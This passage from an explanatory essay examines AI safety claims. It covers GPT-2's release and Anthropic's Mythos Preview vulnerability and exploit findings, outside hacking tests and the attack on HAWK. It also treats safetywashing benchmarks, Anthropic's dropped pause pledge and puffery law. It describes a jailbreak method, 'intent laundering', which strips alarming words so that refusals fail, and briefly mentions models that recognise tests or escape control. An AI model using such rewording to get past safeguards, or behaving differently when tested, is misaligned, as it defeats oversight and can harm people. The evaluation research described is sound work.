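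At that point OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI was more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, including for white supremacists and jihadists, though this was not evidence that anyone had tried.

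OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. If 1 post in 100 came from GPT-2 and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 written by GPT-2 and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

The lack of evidence of misuse doesn't prove there was none, because a successful faker has no reason to come forward and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. But starting in August anyone could download a full-sized copy of the model, and starting in November the original. No flood of GPT-2 propaganda came to light, so the fear about this particular model looks mistaken.

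The fear about the technology has held up better. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, had used its newer models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience as a result. In 2019 propagandists already had people who could write fake posts better than GPT-2 could, so its *marginal risk*, the risk it added to what people could already do, was small.

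### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Mythos Preview on 7 April as evidence that AI could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", with at least one in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the "fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe".

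A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave evidence on both in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. To look for vulnerabilities, they ran copies of the model in containers cut off from the internet. They gave each copy a program and its source code and told it to find a security flaw, starting from a different file each time. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

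One of these searches found a subtle flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had been there for 27 years. Computers number the pieces of data they send each other, and OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. This works if the numbers are close together. But an attacker could send a number about 2 billion away from the expected range, where the subtraction overflows and the sign flips. The number would then test as both below one limit and above a higher one. This should have been impossible, and it led OpenBSD to write to an invalid memory address and crash. An attacker could use the flaw to knock a machine offline, but not to take it over. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

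The evidence on exploits was more alarming. Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since repaired. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

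Anthropic withheld the model from the general public. It also withheld the details of most of the flaws, because more than 99% had not yet been repaired. It published hashes in place of some of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Changing a single letter of the document changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the document. Once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm by recomputing the hash that the company had written it earlier. The hash doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious.

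Under Project Glasswing, 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and other important software. More than 40 other organisations also had access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, it would charge participants $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The project therefore helped defenders and also introduced an expensive new product to some of the world's largest software buyers.

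### The objections in April

In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf noted that Anthropic announced the model without comparing it with existing security tools or giving its rate of false positives, meaning reported flaws that turn out not to exist. She also argued that withholding the model, even from independent evaluators, supported the company's "safety first" image while making its claims harder to check. Henry Ajder, another AI expert, disagreed in the same article. He thought the claims were substantial and did not consider the project "security theatre".

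The missing rate matters because people have to check each report. If a model reports 10,000 flaws and 1,000 are real, a defender or a criminal using the model has to go through nine false reports for every real one. Bruce Schneier made the same complaint on his site in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, writing that Anthropic had shown outsiders a "highlight reel" and that researchers had found that similar models also reported plausible flaws in correct code.

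Anthropic could partly answer this because most of the flaws it described were memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically when the program crashes. Using this check, Carlini and colleagues had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. But the tool can't confirm other kinds of flaw, such as a mistake in how a website checks passwords.

The figure of "thousands" also drew criticism. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, searched the model's 244-page system card, the company's technical account of the model. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on his blog flyingpenguin, he reported that the card's security chapter had no count of newly discovered flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim relied on only 198 manual reviews, in which outside contractors agreed exactly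 with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time.

A sample of 198 is large enough for this purpose. If Anthropic had chosen the reports at random, the true rate of agreement would probably be within about 4 percentage points of 89%. But Anthropic usually sent contractors the flaws that the model had rated most severe, so the result may not apply to the other flaws.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He still gave Anthropic credit for holding it back, and relayed a friend's view that outsiders can't tell real concern from marketing, which is why governments need to oversee releases. Altman, whose company sold a competing model and had made the same kind of announcement about GPT-2, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". David Sacks, who normally treats such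 warnings as exaggerated, conceded that this one was "more on the real side". His concession carries more weight than praise from a partner would, but it was still only an opinion about a model that few outsiders had used.

### Tests by outsiders

The British government's AI Security Institute did get access, and it was the first to publish results that answered part of Khlaaf's objection, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then told it to take over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step task that the testers estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

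By May the institute had tested a newer version, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

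These tests are good evidence that the model could carry out a long attack by itself on a small, poorly protected network once it was inside. They do not establish whether it could do the same on a well-defended network, because the simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute disclosed both limits.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence in June and separated the two skills. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so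 easy that both models got nearly full marks.

Epoch was much less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of computing at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running them.

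AISLE, a security startup, tested this idea with much smaller models. It gave them the relevant code from vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, and even some small, freely available models recognised several of the flaws. This weakens any claim that only Mythos Preview could understand such flaws. It is weaker evidence about finding them, because AISLE had already done part of the search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is faulty, and a small model always recognises the fault but also flags 1 in 10 correct functions. The model would look perfect if tested only on the faulty function, but on the whole program it would raise about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one.

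The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave Mythos Preview one of its hardest tests, because other AI tools had already searched the code. Only one of the five flaws the model reported as "confirmed" was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools had. But most of the world's code has not been checked so carefully, and the curl result doesn't show how the model would do on it.

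In May, The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that the larger problem was handling so many newly found flaws. One interviewee still considered the model an improvement because it found more flaws with simpler instructions. The simpler instructions could matter as much as the model's skill, since more people could then attempt an attack.

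### The attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview also found a weakness in a cryptographic method itself, rather than in faulty code. The method, HAWK, was designed to sign digital documents so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signature. It was a candidate to become a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July, describes an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model found the attack in 60 hours while working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication.

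Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64 would divide that work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

The attack on HAWK is strong evidence for the claim about skill. A false-positive rate doesn't matter here, because mathematicians can check the attack and HAWK's designers accepted it. The attack is weak evidence of harm, since nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. If anything, it supports giving such models to defenders early, so that they can find weaknesses before a standard is adopted. After adoption, companies and governments would have to replace the standard wherever they had installed it.

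### Counting the repairs

In November Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, asked whether Glasswing had lived up to its launch and called its record "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public dashboard, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) added that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

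On the same dashboard, Anthropic (2026) also gives a higher total, saying that maintainers have repaired 629 of the flaws it reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German trade site, explains that the 217 are the ones among those 629 that are also marked "fixed" in the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger since September, but the dashboard's total had risen by 208, from 421 to 629.

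| Figure, November 2026 | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 | Everything the models reported, before anyone checked it | How many are real |
| 6,009 of 6,376 (94.2%) | Findings that outside firms confirmed as real | How serious they are, and whether the other 31,590 are real |
| 4,866 | Findings reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | Whether maintainers are busy, doubtful or have already made a repair |
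| 217 or 629 | Repairs, by the ledger or by the dashboard's total | How many users have installed them |
| 2 of 442 | Published flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers are known to have used | What attackers could do with a model of their own |

The rate Khlaaf had found missing was thus available in part by November, when about 6% of the checked findings had proved false. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the 94.2% includes flaws that somebody already knew about and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without the outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. The results for curl show how much that check can matter. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, accepted six as minor and had yet to judge nine.

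Severity is in doubt too. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. But even if just half of the 6,009 confirmed flaws are serious, that is about 3,000, so the claim of "thousands" may well turn out to be right. (The total includes flaws found after April, some of them by other Claude models.)

The low number of repairs suggests that volunteers can't keep up. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the dashboard. By November the share was 12%, but more than 4,000 reports were still waiting. That backlog counts against Anthropic's hope that an early start would let defenders get ahead. The low number of repairs isn't evidence that the model is harmless. Attackers can still use an unrepaired flaw, so a backlog of 4,866 real flaws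 would be more worrying than a backlog of 400.

Nor do the two attacks using published flaws tell us much about danger. Anthropic reported these flaws to defenders in private so that criminals would not be able to use them, and if that works, the number should be low. The count also leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft found in their own products and quietly repaired. Garrity is right that 442 flaws are only about 0.5% of all those published this year. It doesn't follow that they are unimportant, since some were in software as widely used as OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as KIberblick points out, so it has its own reasons to enter the argument.)

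### Which predictions came true

| Prediction | Could anyone check it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Readers would find GPT-2's text convincing | Yes, with a survey | Largely true |
| People would use GPT-2 to deceive others at scale | Partly, because fakers hide | No strong evidence that they did |
| Language models would make fake content cheaper | Yes, over several years | True of later models |
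| Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws | Yes, as people review the reports | Thousands are real, but the number of serious ones is disputed |
| Others would soon have similar models | Yes | Close to true by May, with GPT-5.5 |
| Their spread could have severe consequences | Not while developers restrict the strongest versions | Mostly untested |

Both developers described fairly accurately what their model could do, but they were much less able to show what people would do with it. This is partly due to the evidence available, since Anthropic could demonstrate an exploit by running it, but OpenAI had no comparable way to demonstrate a future disinformation campaign.

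The last prediction in the table is the most important, but Anthropic's caution makes it hard to test. The company released a stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June, but as of October security professionals still had to qualify for versions with fewer blocks on hacking. If no catastrophe follows, Anthropic can say that its restrictions worked, and its critics can say that there was never much danger. GPT-5.5 reached the public without causing a disaster, but it is only a partial test because, by Epoch's measure, it was several months behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that the danger is real, although OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models involved.

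People who remember GPT-2 often cite it as a reason to dismiss the warning about Mythos Preview. One reader replied to Marcus's article by asking whether anyone remembered OpenAI "saying something similar". GPT-2 is some evidence against the new warning, especially since Amodei and Clark were involved in both, but it is only one case. Under a rule like the one Littlewood and Strigini applied to software teams, a forecaster with no record has an even chance of being right. After one false alarm, the chance falls to 1 in 3, which is still too high to ignore when the danger is serious.

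That calculation also holds only if we know nothing else, and by November we knew a good deal. Propagandists could already hire people who wrote better than GPT-2. Finding and exploiting serious software flaws used to take rare expertise, but Mythos Preview did both overnight for engineers with no security training.

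## How the word "safety" can reassure without evidence

Outsiders could eventually test Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A claim that a model is safe is harder to test, partly because "safe" can mean many things. A developer that calls its chatbot safe might mean that it seldom insults anyone, or that it won't help a terrorist make nerve gas. Customers who know the word from aircraft and medicines may assume the developer has checked for far more than it has.

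### How the word widened

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described how words about harm gradually broaden in meaning, which he called "concept creep." "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It then spread outward to new situations, such as offices and the internet, and downward to milder acts, including one-off or unintentional ones. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" has crept in both directions since people began applying it to AI.

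Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition of safety. Outward creep has added social injustice to the harms it covers, along with the risk that AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation. Downward creep has lowered the threshold for harm to health. Safety engineers used to worry about death, burns and severe trauma, while AI researchers also count anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. They think the technology itself drove much of this expansion. A chatbot can flatter a lonely teenager, which is a risk nuclear engineers never had to consider.

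They have good evidence that the word is now used broadly. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed influence on democracy and "systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. They have weaker evidence that the meaning has expanded, because they mostly compare engineers' standards with what AI researchers and officials write, rather than following one group's usage over time. Extinction is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since death is plainly a harm to human health. They answer that existential risk also includes humanity losing control of its future, which could happen without any deaths.

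Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the wider meaning of "safety". Analysts who consider many kinds of harm can notice how those harms combine, and anyone writing a safety case has to spell out which harms they mean, who would suffer them and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The main drawback they describe is conflict among researchers. After the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but they warn that the word will become useless if everything is a safety issue.

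A broad meaning of "safety" can also let a good average hide a serious failure. If a safety test has 990 questions about rude language and 10 about making weapons, a model that answers the first 990 politely and gives full instructions for all ten weapons would score 99%. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which surveyed 40 tests, found that few scoring systems give severe harms more weight.

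### What counts as safety research

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They think most researchers would agree if asked, but that in practice many treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Some define the field by catastrophes that future systems might cause, while others treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

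Harding and Kirk-Giannini are less interested in how people use the term "AI safety" than in which meaning would be most useful. Their definition makes it easier to see what a study of biased hiring has in common with a study of AI that resists shutdown. It also encourages funders and governments to judge each project by how much harm it could prevent. They argue that if AI safety includes social harms, people who study those harms should have a place in political discussions about it.

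Classifying research by its aim is a poor basis for a safety claim, though it is a sensible way to decide whom to invite to a conference. By that definition, a company that trains a larger model in the hope that it will give fewer wrong answers to medical questions is doing safety research, even if the model also turns out to be better at helping poisoners. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower definition that would exclude this project. It limits "AI safety" to research goals that can be separated, by measurement, from general improvements in what models can do.

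### Old terms with new meanings

Khlaaf and Myers West make a more serious charge than concept creep. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the respected terms of safety engineering but replacing their meanings. Their two main examples are the safety case and red-teaming.

| Term | Established meaning | Meaning among AI developers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
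| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting | Often an argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe or undermine its developer's controls | The use, the setting and a limit on risk that somebody else has set |
| Red-teaming | A realistic staged attack that tests whether an organisation detects it and responds | Trying to make a model produce harmful output, then using the results to improve its safeguards | The organisation that has to notice the attack |

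Khlaaf and Myers West object to a phrase in Google DeepMind's safety framework, "a robustness target set based on a safety case". In older industries the target comes first, ideally from a public decision of the kind Starr wanted for nuclear power, and developers then make a safety case that the system meets it. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case can set the target to suit its system. Other developers use words such as "catastrophe" and "undermine" in their claims without a definition or a number, so it is hard to say what result would prove the claims false.

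They worry most about military buyers, who may see a familiar term and assume that a product meets the standards they know. The hospital in the dosing example could make the same mistake. If the supplier of its language model announced a "safety case", the hospital's managers might reasonably expect an argument about patient safety, but the document might show only that the model can't help build a biological weapon.

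Developers can reply that new hazards need new methods. Engineers didn't design fault trees for a component that might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Terms also change as they move between fields. "Red team" came from Cold War military exercises in which the red side played the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists adapted it long before AI developers did. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that safety thinking can improve tests of what models can do.

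The reply justifies the new methods, but it does not always justify older terms such as "safety case". A developer could call its document "an argument about catastrophic misuse" without changing the analysis, and would lose only the trust that readers place in the older term. Developers who state the use, the setting and the acceptable risk, as Habli and his colleagues recommend, have good grounds for using the term "safety case" even if their methods are new.

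### Two institutes change their names

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He then called for reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineering helps make power plants reliable. They say the word "safety" is so easy to dismiss because of its new meaning.

Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which reversed some of the broadening of "safety" that Fearnley and Habli describe. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

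A change of name doesn't show how much an institute's work has changed. The British institute had already dropped "safety" from its name when it tested Mythos Preview, and the public learned more about the model's dangers from those tests than from many documents with "safety" in the title.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Developers often support their safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. A score looks like evidence, and companies and governments rely partly on such tests when deciding whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a model's score on a safety benchmark can rise simply because the model has become more capable. Ren and colleagues call the practice of presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and they found a way to measure how vulnerable each benchmark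 is to it.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests, so they used it as each model's capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

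The next step was to rank the models by capability, rank them again by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agreed. An invented example with five models shows how this works:

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness quiz | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (rank 1) | 31 (rank 2) | 70 (rank 4) |
| B | 35 (rank 2) | 28 (rank 1) | 55 (rank 2) |
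| C | 50 (rank 3) | 44 (rank 3) | 90 (rank 5) |
| D | 65 (rank 4) | 52 (rank 4) | 40 (rank 1) |
| E | 80 (rank 5) | 67 (rank 5) | 60 (rank 3) |

Spearman's rank correlation, when no two models tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the quiz, only A and B have changed places, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resistance to manipulation, Σ*d*² = 9 + 0 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 26 and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

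Suppose one company made both D and E, and E is just a larger version of D. The company could accurately announce that its new model scored 15 points higher for truthfulness. But the quiz ranks models almost exactly as a general ability test does, so the higher score mostly means that E knows more.

The real benchmarks varied just as widely. These are some of the results of Ren and colleagues, who write the correlations as percentages:

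| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising models that know more than their supervisors | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising right and wrong | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups of people equally | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
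| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams, which try to measure the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. The negative figures in the table mean that more capable models generally did worse. A developer that reports only TruthfulQA will therefore tend to find that its models become safer as they grow, while one that reports only WMDP will tend to find that they become less safe.

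How testers calculate a score can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Testers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that states 95% and is right 95% of the time. But in the simplest version of the calculation, the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, which is about five times better. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%.

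This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Ren and colleagues mention companies that want to look responsible and researchers who want grants. They also describe "safety by association", in which work counts as safety research because a well-known safety team published it. They say Google DeepMind misused a benchmark when it reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. The test's creators had included that part as an ordinary question-answering exercise for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

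A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety improvement is unreal. If a larger model makes fewer dosing errors, the hospital's patients are better protected against those errors, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues complain that the developer takes credit for safety progress that would have come anyway, and that the same model may have become more useful to someone who builds weapons. A low correlation also proves little. A benchmark that scored models at random would have no correlation with capability and would measure nothing.

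### Testing the tests

More recent work has found problems that a correlation with capability would not reveal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (how many of the records that the model calls unsafe really are) with recall (how many of the unsafe records it catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches them all, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and

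F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 real models with usable results, although the program responds the same way whether or not there is danger.

The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently, so a developer could choose the ranking that made its model look safest. Among 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score measures how much of each task the agent completes, not whether it refuses, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

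Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion themselves. In their first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to be bad at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven of the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so any result from a handful of models needs caution. Even after allowing for general knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do well on a separate test of resistance to harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72. Some safety scores evidently measure more than capability, though this evidence covers only one kind of harm.

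Many benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) suspected that models were reacting to alarming words in the requests. They removed those words from the requests in three widely used sets but kept the harmful aim, then tried both versions on ten models per set. Another language model judged the answers.

| Set of requests | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, new wording |
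|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The original figures would have supported a claim that these models refuse nearly all harmful requests. The new figures suggest that the models had mostly learned to recognise a style of writing that few real criminals would use. An answer to a reworded request counted only if it was practical as well as harmful, so the comparison may slightly understate the change. The experiment didn't measure what anyone could do with the answers, so the figures don't show how much harm would follow in practice. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and benefits if customers lose faith in the free sets.

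They also found that many of AdvBench's 520 requests are near copies of one another, and only 207 remained after they removed the duplicates. By the formula for failure-free trials, 520 refusals in a row would suggest a failure rate below about 0.6%, but 207 would suggest only that it is below about 1.4%. Neither figure applies to requests in a different style.

Even the names of the scores can mislead. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 benchmarks, argues that different tests often use the same name for scores they calculate in different ways. A developer can also advertise a score of 99% when nearly every model gets close to full marks, although the benchmark can then no longer distinguish between them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

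### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company's reputation can also reassure people long after its policies have changed. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this promise could have forced the company to stop while its competitors carried on. The promise gave outsiders a better reason than any other part of the policy to believe that Anthropic would put safety ahead of its business.

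Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Kaplan argued that the world is no safer if one developer pauses while the others keep developing quickly. The new policy replaces the promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on.

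Kaplan's argument is reasonable but incomplete. If the most careful of four companies stops for six months, the other three will build the most advanced models, and the careful one may lose the chance to study them. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable to outsiders because it would apply even when inconvenient. A company that will stop only if its rivals stop may have a wise policy, but it has given the public less reason to trust it over those rivals.

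According to the blog, investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it. The blog notes that this timing can't show that money was the reason. Khlaaf is harsher in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, and that from the start its policies neglected ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. If she is right that the promise was only a veneer, though, removing it made the company more honest without making it much more dangerous.

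Seven months later, when Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company also defended itself by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy contains real procedures, but it has kept its name through several revisions. A reader who remembered the 2023 version would have found the reference more reassuring than the current text justified.

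### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where Ren and several of his co-authors worked, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

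The letter's signatories include two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligent AI would kill everyone, signed it. So did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People who disagree so deeply about the danger can't be vouching for a shared estimate of it. Exame observes that the letter accuses the company over its conduct and is not a technical test of its models. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded the rival developer xAI.

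Each charge needs its own evidence. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* gives some support for the claim about racing. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and Claude reportedly made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, as charged, but the statement's word "quietly" is unfair in that case, because the company published the new policy and Kaplan explained the decision to a national magazine.

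The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a draft federal bill from the company that would have overridden much state law. He found the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others.

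The final charge, "not a safe AI company", is as untestable as the branding it attacks because it doesn't specify a product, a use or an acceptable level of risk. At most, it can reasonably mean that the public shouldn't take Anthropic's reputation as proof that its models are safe, which is clear without a Nobel laureate's expertise.

In October, Amodei had answered a similar list of complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. His reply listed what Anthropic had done for safety and the public good, including supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He added that a critic could invent a selfish motive for any of these. Mowshowitz agreed that these actions had cost the company a great deal, though he thought other considerations had compelled several of them. The list is decent evidence that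 Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. It doesn't replace the promise to pause, from which outsiders would have known in advance when the company had to stop.

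## What the law asks of a safety claim

The Center for AI Safety could call Anthropic unsafe without naming a product or a standard because it was writing an open letter. But a lawyer who sues a company for calling its product safe has to show what the company led people to believe, and that this belief was false or the company had no good grounds for it.

American law allows sellers some *puffery*, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that a reasonable buyer wouldn't rely on it, such as "the best coffee in the world". "This coffee contains no caffeine" is a factual claim, because a laboratory could prove it false. "Our AI is safe" could be puffery or a factual claim, depending on the context.

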